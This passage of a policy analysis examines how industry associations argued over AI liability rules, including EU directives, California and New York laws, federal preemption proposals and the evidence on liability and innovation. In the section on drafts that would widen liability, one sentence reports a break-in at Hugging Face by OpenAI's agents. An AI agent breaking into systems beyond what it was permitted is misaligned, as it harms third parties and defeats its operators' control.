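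CCIA was cautious about the safe harbour in an early version of Connecticut's SB 5. It wanted predictable approval deadlines, clear document requirements, and protection against "retroactive second-guessing" of companies that had followed approved standards. Without these, it feared, the programme would be one more set of rules to comply with. The last condition matters most to victims, because the injured person would bear the loss if a company followed an approved standard that turned out to be inadequate. The EU's Expert Group had rejected a similar idea in 2019.

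An association's views also differ from those of individual companies in its industry. Anthropic supported SB 53 while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were still asking for amendments. It argued that the bill would make practices it already followed legal duties for its competitors, so that no company could gain an advantage by cutting its safety programme. A company with such a programme has an interest in that outcome, but an association cannot easily make the same argument for members that would have to spend more. Similarly, one developer's support for a liability shield would be little evidence of what employers and other deployers want, since they might have to pay claims from which the developer was exempt.

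CCIA set out its general position in December 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) summarises a review that warns of "expansive liability provisions", including proposals to make developers liable for what users do. CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, called for safeguards that "hold appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct". Her statement does not specify who the appropriate actors are when a developer's model and a user's choice both contribute to the harm. Colorado divides the damages by fault, which is the most specific rule on this question that any of these states has enacted.

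### New York City and the right to sue

The latest dispute over private lawsuits is in New York City, where the City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills on 5 October 2026. Together, the bills included civil penalties, possible criminal penalties, private rights of action and "bounties", or payments to whistleblowers. The private rights of action would give injured New Yorkers a way to sue that neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 provides.

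The US Chamber of Commerce objected that private lawsuits and bounties "may encourage speculative litigation" and raise costs without necessarily making AI safer (Tomkowitz 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber wanted clear safety standards, cooperation between government and companies, and predictable enforcement. It also asked the council to consider whether it needed the bills, now that the state had the RAISE Act.

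The RAISE Act is a poor substitute for most of the package. It applies to a few frontier developers and mainly requires them to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents, while the city's bills also cover chatbots, advertisements and deepfakes. The Chamber's stronger complaint was that several bills would enforce standards the city had not yet written. A company cannot tell whether it complies with a standard before it is written, and a private right of action would make that uncertainty more expensive because any number of claimants could sue.

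Tomkowitz gave no figures on speculative lawsuits. A private right of action raises costs for companies, including some that have done nothing wrong, but public enforcement depends on how many cases an attorney general has the staff and the will to bring. Colorado set aside $46,190 for its Attorney General's work on the new act in the first year, enough for less than half of one full-time post. The Chamber supported protecting employees and contractors who report genuine safety concerns in good faith, but opposed paying them for reporting.

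## The campaign for federal law to override state AI rules

Since 2025, industry associations have been asking Congress for a federal law that overrides state AI rules, an effect lawyers call preemption. The US Chamber made a local version of this argument when it told New York's council that a state law already dealt with frontier developers. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI.

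The effect on liability depends on which state law Congress overrides. Some state statutes, such as California's SB 53 and AB 316, are written specifically for AI. Ordinary tort law, which includes negligence and much of product liability, comes largely from court decisions and applies to ladders as well as robots. If Congress overrode only the AI statutes, the warehouse worker with the broken leg could still sue the robot's maker in California, but without AB 316 the maker could again argue that the robot had acted on its own. If Congress also overrode tort law and put no federal claim in its place, he could not sue the maker.

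A preemption clause can block tort claims without mentioning tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence and strict liability claims. Courts often presume that Congress leaves areas of traditional state authority alone, a doctrine that Hung (2026) discusses in relation to AI. But the Supreme Court has declined to apply that presumption where a statute contains an express preemption clause. An injured person therefore needs the clause to explicitly preserve generally applicable law.

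### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The ban covered civil liability requirements, except where a generally applicable law imposed the same requirement on comparable technology. Ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, but AB 316, which California adopted later that year, probably would not have, because it takes a defence away only from companies that develop or use AI.

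CCIA supported the proposal. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) describes the rules to be pre-empted as those that "single out AI for special restrictions". CCIA also objects to private rights of action, arguing that even one such right could freeze a whole category of AI tools if insurers refused to cover the risk.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz introduced a nearly identical version without the House's exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium. A budget bill of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern the budget. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants. The think tank thought the new wording still put the whole $42.5 billion grant programme at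 risk, not just the $500 million the bill added.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted for removal, since even Cruz voted for it once the proposal was clearly going to fail.

### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

Supporters tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. S&P Global (2025) reported that the US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium through either that bill or an executive order. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

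The smaller part of the estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. Wagener expected the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He used CCIA's own research finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and assumed that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gave a 3% improvement, which he assumed contractors would pass on in full through lower prices. This calculation is correct only if the 20% increase means that another 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 of every 100 already used it, a 20% increase would add eight, and the saving would be less than $16 billion.

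The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or $659 billion in that year. It was the lowest of four forecasts he compared. He assumed the gain would build gradually, multiplied each year's amount by 17.3%, the average federal share of national output, and added up the results.

This part of the estimate assumes that AI adds nothing to growth unless Congress overrides the states. Wagener's table compares the Congressional Budget Office's baseline with output under preemption, and the difference is the entire AI gain. Yet Wagener claims only that without preemption adoption "would likely slow significantly". If AI delivered Penn Wharton's 1.5% anyway and preemption increased that gain by a fifth, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion, a quarter of the headline figure.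 The fifth is also a guess, since nobody has measured how much state AI laws slow adoption.

The estimate also does not subtract anything for accidents or discrimination that state laws might prevent. In May, Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The tax part later grew from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because the earlier version added the same $120 billion to output every year, while the later one assumed the annual gain would keep growing.

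Neither version gives a separate figure for liability. In November Wagener extended his warning about private rights of action to lawsuits by "a hostile state attorney general", but he gave no example of a tool that liability had stalled. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's new law give injured people no new right to sue, so in those states his warning applies mainly to public enforcement.

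Jordan Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that 65% of small businesses worry about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, but the figure does not measure actual costs. Most small businesses use AI rather than build it, so laws on frontier developers impose no duties on them, though laws on hiring tools may.

Preemption failed in the defence bill, as it had in the budget bill. On 2 December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

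### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and a state willing to lose the federal money can keep its law. The order also does little about ordinary liability, because a jury can find a developer careless without applying an AI statute that the task force could challenge. Connecticut's legislature passed its AI act less than five months after the order. On 7 May, CCIA asked the governor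 to veto the act, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA wanted a single national standard, and its president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership in AI. But he added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

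### The FRONTIER Act

The debate in Washington changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in how Trump administration officials talked about AI risk. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

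Bullock thought this was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption made it do more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, as saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules would cover. This won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

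The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger developers must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The very largest must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks. The US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

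Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, including negligence and product liability law. The worker's claim against the robot's maker would continue as before, and AB 316 would apply to it, because that law concerns defences in court, which fall outside the three areas.

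The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the act's preemption section would override. SB 53 and the RAISE Act create little liability for harm, so overriding them would remove little. A new state law with a duty of reasonable care, like the one associations fought in SB 1047, might well survive, because a duty of care is not a duty to disclose, hire an auditor or report an incident. Companies could argue otherwise by citing another clause, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no obligations on developers over training or release. A court would have to decide whether that condition only limits the protection or implies a wider ban.

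Section 9 also protects more companies than the rest of the bill regulates. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the bill's federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. States could not require smaller developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and federal law would not require it either.

The bill grants verification organisations immunity from lawsuits. If one of them carelessly approved a model that then carried out a cyberattack causing $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the grid's owner could not sue the verifier. The only exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A verifier that followed its federal obligations cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The owner could still sue the developer, but in a state that divides damages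 by fault, it might never recover the verifier's share. Trahan's summary of the bill does not mention the immunity.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, according to Targeted News Service. The revision changes the clause to floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

| Proposal | State AI statutes | Ordinary tort law |
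| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Mostly unenforceable for ten years | Survives if it treats AI like comparable technology |
| Executive Order 14365 | Remain in force unless a court strikes them down, but the state may lose grants | No direct effect |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | More protective laws survive | No sign of a change |

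A federal floor offers the associations very little, because companies would have to meet the federal duties and still check each state for a stricter law. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill.

### Drafts that would widen liability

While the preemption clause shrank, other members of Congress worked on proposals to make developers liable for more harm. In September three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill with a duty of care. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block unsafe releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar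 with the talks.

The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it replaced state negligence law too, people with smaller injuries could be worse off than before, because the federal duty of care would cover only catastrophes. If it left negligence law alone, the associations would get the single rulebook they wanted, but also a duty much like the one they had opposed in California. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would place a wider duty on developers, to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

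Trahan followed on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are people harmed by an AI system that someone else was using, such as a person defrauded with a cloned voice. Trahan treated regulation and liability as complements, proposing audit rules in one bill and easier lawsuits in another, whereas CCIA and its allies usually argue that regulation makes further liability unnecessary.

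The newsletter Transformer reported in December that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The draft has one Republican backer. It appears to come from the outline that *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's revision.

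Individual developers were lobbying too. Anthropic circulated its own federal bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They can use the floor version, which came out just over two weeks after the election. The election may have encouraged the change in that version, but Trahan had been narrowing the preemption since June.

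A broad moratorium, which failed twice in a Republican Congress, now has almost no chance of passing. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would need support from both parties. Winning that support now requires larger concessions than it did then. Democrats can ask for audits, a duty of care or easier lawsuits in return for any limit on the states, and the associations will have to decide which of these they can accept.

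The trade associations can probably still stop a federal liability law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto it. Stopping bills in Brussels and Sacramento left companies under existing law, but stopping a federal bill would leave in place the state laws the associations have spent two years trying to override, and state legislators can keep adding to those.

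## The recurring arguments and the evidence for them

The associations made seven main arguments in these episodes. The table shows where each of them appeared.

| Argument | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing law is enough | Robots resolution, PLD, AILD, AI Act | SB 1047, Connecticut, New York City |
| No one has shown a gap | Robots resolution, PLD, AILD | SB 1047, Connecticut |
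| Wait until earlier laws or guidance have proved themselves | AILD | SB 1047 |
| New rules deter investment and hurt small firms | All four episodes | SB 1047, New York City, preemption campaign |
| Software is unlike physical goods | PLD | Not a main argument |
| Developers cannot control what others do | PLD | SB 1047, SB 53, preemption campaign |
| Divergent rules raise costs | PLD | SB 1047, Connecticut, preemption campaign |

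The associations offered little evidence for most of these claims. Economists and lawyers have examined several of the claims, though often in studies of products other than AI.

### Existing law and the missing cases

Associations that consider existing law sufficient usually add that nobody has shown a gap in it. ITI reported that the technology industry had opposed even reviewing the PLD because there was no concrete evidence of specific shortcomings.

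The lack of court cases in 2022 fits this position, but a gap in the law could also explain it, because people who cannot afford to prove a claim do not sue. Legal experts consulted for the European Commission expected AI to raise victims' costs in almost every national system they studied, and often to more than double the fees for legal and technical expertise. For Austria, they estimated that AI would add about €6,500 to the lowest lawyers' fees and €58,000 to the highest. Someone with a €5,000 loss would probably give up when facing those fees. These are forecasts that the Commission requested while preparing its own proposal, so they do not prove a gap either.

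Courts may eventually settle whether laws written for humans can deal with breaches by a company's AI models and agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of this question.

Waiting for such evidence is reasonable up to a point, and Buiten and colleagues advise lawmakers to balance anticipating new technology against learning from experience. But the new PLD covers only products sold from 9 December 2026, and cases take years, so courts may not rule on its presumptions until the 2030s. Those rulings also won't provide evidence about harms the PLD leaves out, such as discrimination. For this reason, civil society groups asked the Commission in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) to start work on replacement rules immediately.

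### What firms told Ipsos

The Commission's assessment of the AILD called liability the "most recurrent barrier" to adopting AI. Its source was a telephone survey of 9,640 firms in 30 countries, which Ipsos carried out between January and March 2020. The results, which Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020) set out in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, do not quite support the Commission's description:

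| Obstacle to using AI | Firms that called it a major obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring staff with the right skills | 57% |
| Cost of adoption | 52% |
| Cost of adapting operations | 49% |
| Lack of outside funding | 36% |
| Liability for damage caused by AI | 33% |
| Strict standards for data exchange | 33% |
| Need for new laws or regulation | 29% |

These percentages are shares of the EU firms that considered the obstacle relevant to them. Only 59% considered liability relevant, so about a fifth of all firms saw it as a major obstacle. Among firms planning to adopt AI within two years, liability ranked first of the external obstacles, at 43%, but these firms named both skills and cost more often.

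Each side can use the survey because the question referred only to "liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence". A firm might have named it out of fear of lawsuits, which would support the associations, or because it could not tell how courts would apply the law, which would support the Commission's case for clearer rules. A firm that named it because it expected to pay for its software supplier's mistakes might even welcome stricter liability for developers. This last group could be large, since 59% of the firms using AI had bought ready-made systems.

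The timing somewhat supports the Commission's position. In early 2020 the EU had no liability rules specific to AI, so the firms were worried about existing law, which the associations considered adequate. The survey also does little to support the claim that liability mainly troubles small firms. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 31% called it a major obstacle, compared with 38% of those with 250 or more.

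The Commission also estimated that legal uncertainty and differences between national rules affected between €1.7 billion and €5 billion of the EU's AI market in 2021. The calculation used the survey's percentages, so it does not independently confirm them.

### What liability does to innovation

Associations on both continents have warned that liability would slow innovation. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* (Bauer and Sisto, 2023), written for the think tank ECIPE, made the economic case for this claim. It found that output was lower where businesses perceived more legal uncertainty, especially in digital industries. But its indices covered legal risks of every kind, so the results cannot show how much of the difference is due to liability rules. It also assumed that the new Product Liability Directive would increase uncertainty, although settling whether software is a product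 might reduce it.

More direct evidence comes from medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. It records the years when each firm applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device and the years when it faced mass lawsuits over a particular type of device. It then compares the same firm's applications for the same type of device with and without litigation.

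Galasso and Luo found that during litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the firms being sued were around 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type in dispute. Other firms selling that type of device also slowed down, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The study found no slowdown in other types of device and no fall in patents. The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

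One objection is that a troubled product might attract lawsuits and also give its maker other reasons to hold back. Galasso and Luo tested this using two events that changed how likely lawsuits were. The FDA had kept 5.8 million reports of injuries and malfunctions out of its public database between 1999 and 2019, and firms faced fewer lawsuits where the public could not see the reports. Lawsuits also fell after *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008 for devices that had gone through the strictest approval process. Both tests confirmed the main result.

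The study supports a narrow version of the associations' warning, because it found that mass litigation delays new products but that the delay is local and temporary. The study does not show what happens when a legislature changes the rules before anyone sues. Lawyers also advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because claimants may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. That advice would be hard to follow for a developer that updates its software every week.

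Galasso and Luo's earlier work gives results in both directions. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation* (Crotti, 2016) reports that they found 14% fewer medical device patents in US states that had limited doctors' liability. Doctors who face lawsuits have a reason to buy safer equipment, so liability for users can create a market for safer technology. Likewise, an employer might pay more for well-tested robots if it could have to compensate the people they injure.

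The associations' best evidence is about suppliers. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that the increased risk for suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants, though not the suppliers' own patenting. Large suppliers had withdrawn from the market because their possible liability was out of proportion to what they earned from it. A small firm that sells a cheap software component to a robot maker is in a similar position, but a large AI developer that earns substantial revenue from its customers' products is not, unless the possible damages are also enormous.

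*Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) studies the opposite change, when *Riegel* shielded some devices from state claims. Approvals then rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones, which suggests that liability had discouraged some risky devices, but approval counts do not show whether patients were better off.

The amount of liability also matters. Research on large American firms in the 1980s, which Nannini (2025) reviews in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, found that moderate expected liability costs were associated with more product innovation and very high costs with less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes the wider literature as mixed and adds that stricter liability sometimes does little to improve safety. Almost none of this research concerns AI, so neither the associations nor their opponents can say where liability costs under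 the revised PLD fall between moderate and very high.

### One EU rule or 27 national ones

Nannini used the associations' own complaint about divergent rules to argue that withdrawing the AILD made the law more complicated. For harms outside the PLD, such as discrimination, companies face 27 national regimes with different rules on evidence, the burden of proof and causation. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, so a company that sells the same recruitment software in ten countries must assess ten sets of rules. Large American companies can spread the legal costs over more revenue than a European start-up can. Governments may also write their own rules after an accident, which would widen the differences.

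Nannini's figures do not measure the cost of liability rules that differ between countries. One is an estimate that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation cut companies' profits by 8.1%, and small firms' profits by 8.5%. That regulation is a single EU law, though national authorities apply it differently, so its cost is poor evidence for the benefits of common rules. Nannini calls the analysis conceptual and asks for quantitative studies.

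The best reply is that the AILD would have left 27 separate regimes in place. It set only a minimum, so countries could keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants, and it mostly left the definition of fault to national law. A company would still have needed legal advice in every country. Some governments also disliked the change itself. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit, and France thought the proposal might "do more harm than good".

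Buiten and colleagues questioned the need for EU-wide AI liability rules in 2021. They preferred to harmonise liability only in sectors that already had EU safety rules, partly because countries can learn from each other's experiments. Google and Vodafone supported their study, but it also recommended treating software as a product, which many technology associations opposed.

This reply weakens Nannini's claim without refuting it. A common minimum would have narrowed the differences and might have reduced the pressure on governments to legislate separately. So far the withdrawal has mostly preserved the old differences, but it will have added complexity if several governments now write their own AI liability rules.

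### Software, control and misuse

Bauer and Sisto repeat the associations' argument that software differs from physical goods because bugs are inherent and developers can fix them remotely. But being able to fix bugs easily is a reason to hold developers liable, since they can prevent the next accident more cheaply than anyone else. Bauer and Sisto argue more convincingly that general-purpose software has so many uses that insurers struggle to estimate the risk.

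Both points rest on the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several parties can each reduce the risk, a rule that exempts one of them encourages it to do too little. The warehouse robot is an example, because the software developer and the employer can each take a precaution that the other cannot easily take. The developer can test the robot once on images of kneeling people, which benefits every customer, and the employer can keep robots out of an aisle where someone is working.

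*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) partly supports the associations' claim. Developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how customers will use the models. Deployers know how the models will be used but are often smaller and less technically capable. Buiten and colleagues expect control to shift from users to producers as systems become more autonomous, which would weaken the associations' argument over time.

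Deliberate misuse is a harder case, because the user is more to blame than the developer. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier conclude that users should pay for the harm they cause others if they can afford to. If they cannot, the most efficient rule in their basic model makes the manufacturer pay the shortfall. Suppose a fraudster with €50,000 uses a voice-cloning tool to steal and spend €1 million. Under this rule, the fraudster would pay €50,000 and the tool's maker €950,000. Hay and Spier warn that the rule can work worse than user-only liability, for example when users differ in wealth.

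This reasoning counts against the associations' position on SB 1047. Hardly anyone who used a model to cause $500 million of damage could pay for the damage. A smaller developer might not be able to pay either, which is an argument for insurance or for safety rules that apply before harm occurs.

The associations also wanted California to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the models themselves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show a risk of this approach. In their model, a developer builds a general AI model, another firm adapts it, and the two share the revenue. If the law sets a weak safety standard only for the adapting firm, the developer can cut its own safety work and rely on the other firm to make up for it.

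In a simple version of the model, each unit of safety in the final product brings in €4 million, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost in millions of euros is the square of the units of safety it adds, so one unit costs €1 million and two cost €4 million.

| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Adapting firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
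| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | €3m | €3m |
| 1.9 for the final product only | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | €3.8m | €0.19m |
| 1.1 for the developer's model and 2.2 for the final product | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | €3.19m | €3.19m |

The rule on the final product makes that product less safe than no rule would, and it moves most of the profit to the developer. Rules for both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. Each company had previously held back on safety work because it paid the full cost of its own work but received only half the revenue.

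The model assumes perfect enforcement and concerns safety standards, so it applies only indirectly to liability. Its result also depends on modeling choices. In the different model used in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a rule for downstream products does not reduce anyone's investment in safety. Together, the two models show that regulating only how AI is used can backfire, but not how often it would.

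### Arguments that conflict

AmCham EU's *Feedback on Product Liability Directive proposal* (2022) warned that the new directive would lead to inconsistencies between member states and hinder innovation. Its *Joint statement* (2025) called for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to bring national rules closer together. CCIA joined that call in Brussels and then campaigned in Washington for a single national standard.

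These positions are compatible if the associations wanted uniform rules only when those rules also limited liability. The AILD would have set a minimum standard that countries could exceed, whereas the preemption CCIA wanted would have removed state rules. Businesses in the Commission's consultation made the same distinction, opposing minimum rules on strict liability far more often than uniform ones. However, if the twelve associations had cared mainly about uniformity, they could have asked lawmakers to make the AILD fully uniform, but they asked for its withdrawal.

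The argument that existing law already works for victims also conflicts with the argument that easier proof would be very expensive. If victims with sound claims already win, easier proof should change few results, so a high cost to companies may mean that many victims now lose claims they deserve to win. Bauer and Sisto suggest that the cost could instead come from companies settling weak claims to avoid revealing trade secrets or paying for a long lawsuit. That could happen, but nobody has measured how many of the extra claims would be weak.

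Critics preferred different laws depending on which proposal they were opposing. Bauer and Sisto, criticising the PLD in 2023, thought the AILD might be better suited to AI, though they had doubts about its presumption of causation. In 2025, the associations opposing the AILD argued that the PLD made it unnecessary.

### What the members have at stake

The associations' positions often follow from whether their members make AI, build it into machines, use it or insure it.

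| Members | What they gain from | Position that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and software developers | Liability for deployers and misusers | CCIA and ITI opposed strict liability for standalone software |
| Makers of machines and devices | Sharing liability with software suppliers | Associations of car parts suppliers and medical device makers leaned towards including software in the PLD |
| Firms that use AI | Being able to claim against developers | Eurochambres saw a use for the AILD, and small firms in the consultations often wanted new rules |
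| Insurers | Losses they can predict | Insurance Europe joined the call to rethink the PLD |

An association's membership predicts its position better when the dispute is about which company should pay than when it is about whether to create new liability at all. Machine makers accepted strict liability for built-in software, but Orgalim joined the software associations against the AILD. CalChamber led the opposition to SB 1047, although the bill imposed no duties on most employers and might have protected them from attacks on power grids or payment systems. Companies may find it easier to imagine being sued than being the victim, as the Commission suspected. A general association may also give more weight to the few members that a bill would affect most.

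Insurance Europe and its co-signatories warned that the PLD changes would "open the door to a litigation culture", even though more liability means more demand for insurance. Bauer and Sisto cite a rough Commission estimate that the changes would raise companies' liability premiums by 25% on average. Insurers can still lose money if claims rise faster than they expected, and they have few past claims for predicting the cost of accidents involving AI.

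## How positions changed between 2017 and 2026

Some contradictions in the associations' arguments appear only when comparing what the same association wrote in different years. Four associations published enough on EU liability law to compare: BusinessEurope, AmCham EU, CCIA Europe (CCIA's Brussels office) and Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Before the Commission made its proposals in September 2022, all four argued that the Product Liability Directive (PLD) did not need rewriting. AmCham EU and CCIA Europe later cited the rewritten PLD as a reason to drop the AI Liability Directive (AILD).

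| Association | Before the proposals | While lawmakers debated the new PLD | After the new PLD passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BusinessEurope | 2017 and 2022: the PLD suits new technology | 2023: keep standalone software out of the PLD, and accept fault-based rules for AI in principle | Did not sign the 2025 call to withdraw the AILD |
| AmCham EU | January 2022: no change to the PLD and no AI liability law | December 2022: keep standalone software out. 2023: supports many of the changes | 2025: the PLD now covers AI, so withdraw the AILD |
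| CCIA Europe | 2021: do not extend the PLD to software | 2022: criticises the PLD proposal, not the AILD. 2023: asks for limits on software liability | 2025: signs the call to withdraw the AILD |
| Bitkom | 2021: no need to revise the PLD | 2022: welcomes the AILD, then rejects it two months later | 2025: comments on the wording of the German law |

### Defending the old directive

BusinessEurope first defended the 1985 directive as flexible, arguing in *Liability for defective products* (2017), a reply to a Commission consultation, that the directive's broad principles could cover smart devices and the cloud. It accepted that completely autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, might need separate rules. EUnited had made almost the same exception two months earlier. In *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022), BusinessEurope no longer used autonomy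 as the test. It wanted "solid evidence" before any AI liability rules were introduced, and wanted them only for specific high-risk uses.

One reason to drop the exception is that national traffic and aviation laws already covered autonomous cars and drones, as Bitkom's *Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2020) points out. That is a fair point about cars, but those laws do not cover a robot in a warehouse.

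Flexibility became less attractive to BusinessEurope once the Commission proposed to write software into the Product Liability Directive. In April 2023, the federation wanted to confine the directive to tangible products and the software inside them, and it was concerned that the new text might cover cloud services. Unless it was thinking in 2017 only of devices that connect to the cloud, it had praised the old directive for a breadth that it did not want in the new one.

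AmCham EU opposed EU action most firmly. In *Civil liability* (2022), its reply to the Commission's consultation, it wrote that "no EU action is required at this point" and argued that the PLD already applied to products with built-in AI, even highly autonomous ones. CCIA Europe took a similar position in *CCIA Responds to EU consultation on Civil liability and AI* (2021), where it saw no "real-world evidence" that the existing rules kept consumers from getting compensation.

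Bitkom's *Product Liability for AI* (2021) argued that German courts already presumed a defect when a product injured someone despite proper use, or when it broke safety rules. In Bitkom's view, opaque AI was therefore mainly a problem for the manufacturer, who had to prove that the system was not to blame. If so, the PLD's new presumptions should have changed little in Germany. BusinessEurope nevertheless called the presumption based on safety rules disproportionate.

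### First reactions to the AILD

Trade associations' early response to the AILD was milder than later opposition might suggest. On the day the Commission published both proposals, Bitkom (2022) welcomed the AILD for settling some basic questions and asked for legal clarity as quickly as possible. It particularly liked the absence of strict liability. CCIA Europe's *Product and AI Liability* (2022) mostly attacks the product liability proposal. CCIA wrote that software "has never done any physical harm in itself". On AI, it commended the Commission for taking the AI Act into account and warned in general terms against excessive regulation. The trade press took this as approval, with MLex running the headline *Tech companies welcome AI liability rules, criticize product liability for software*, but CCIA's own words were more guarded.

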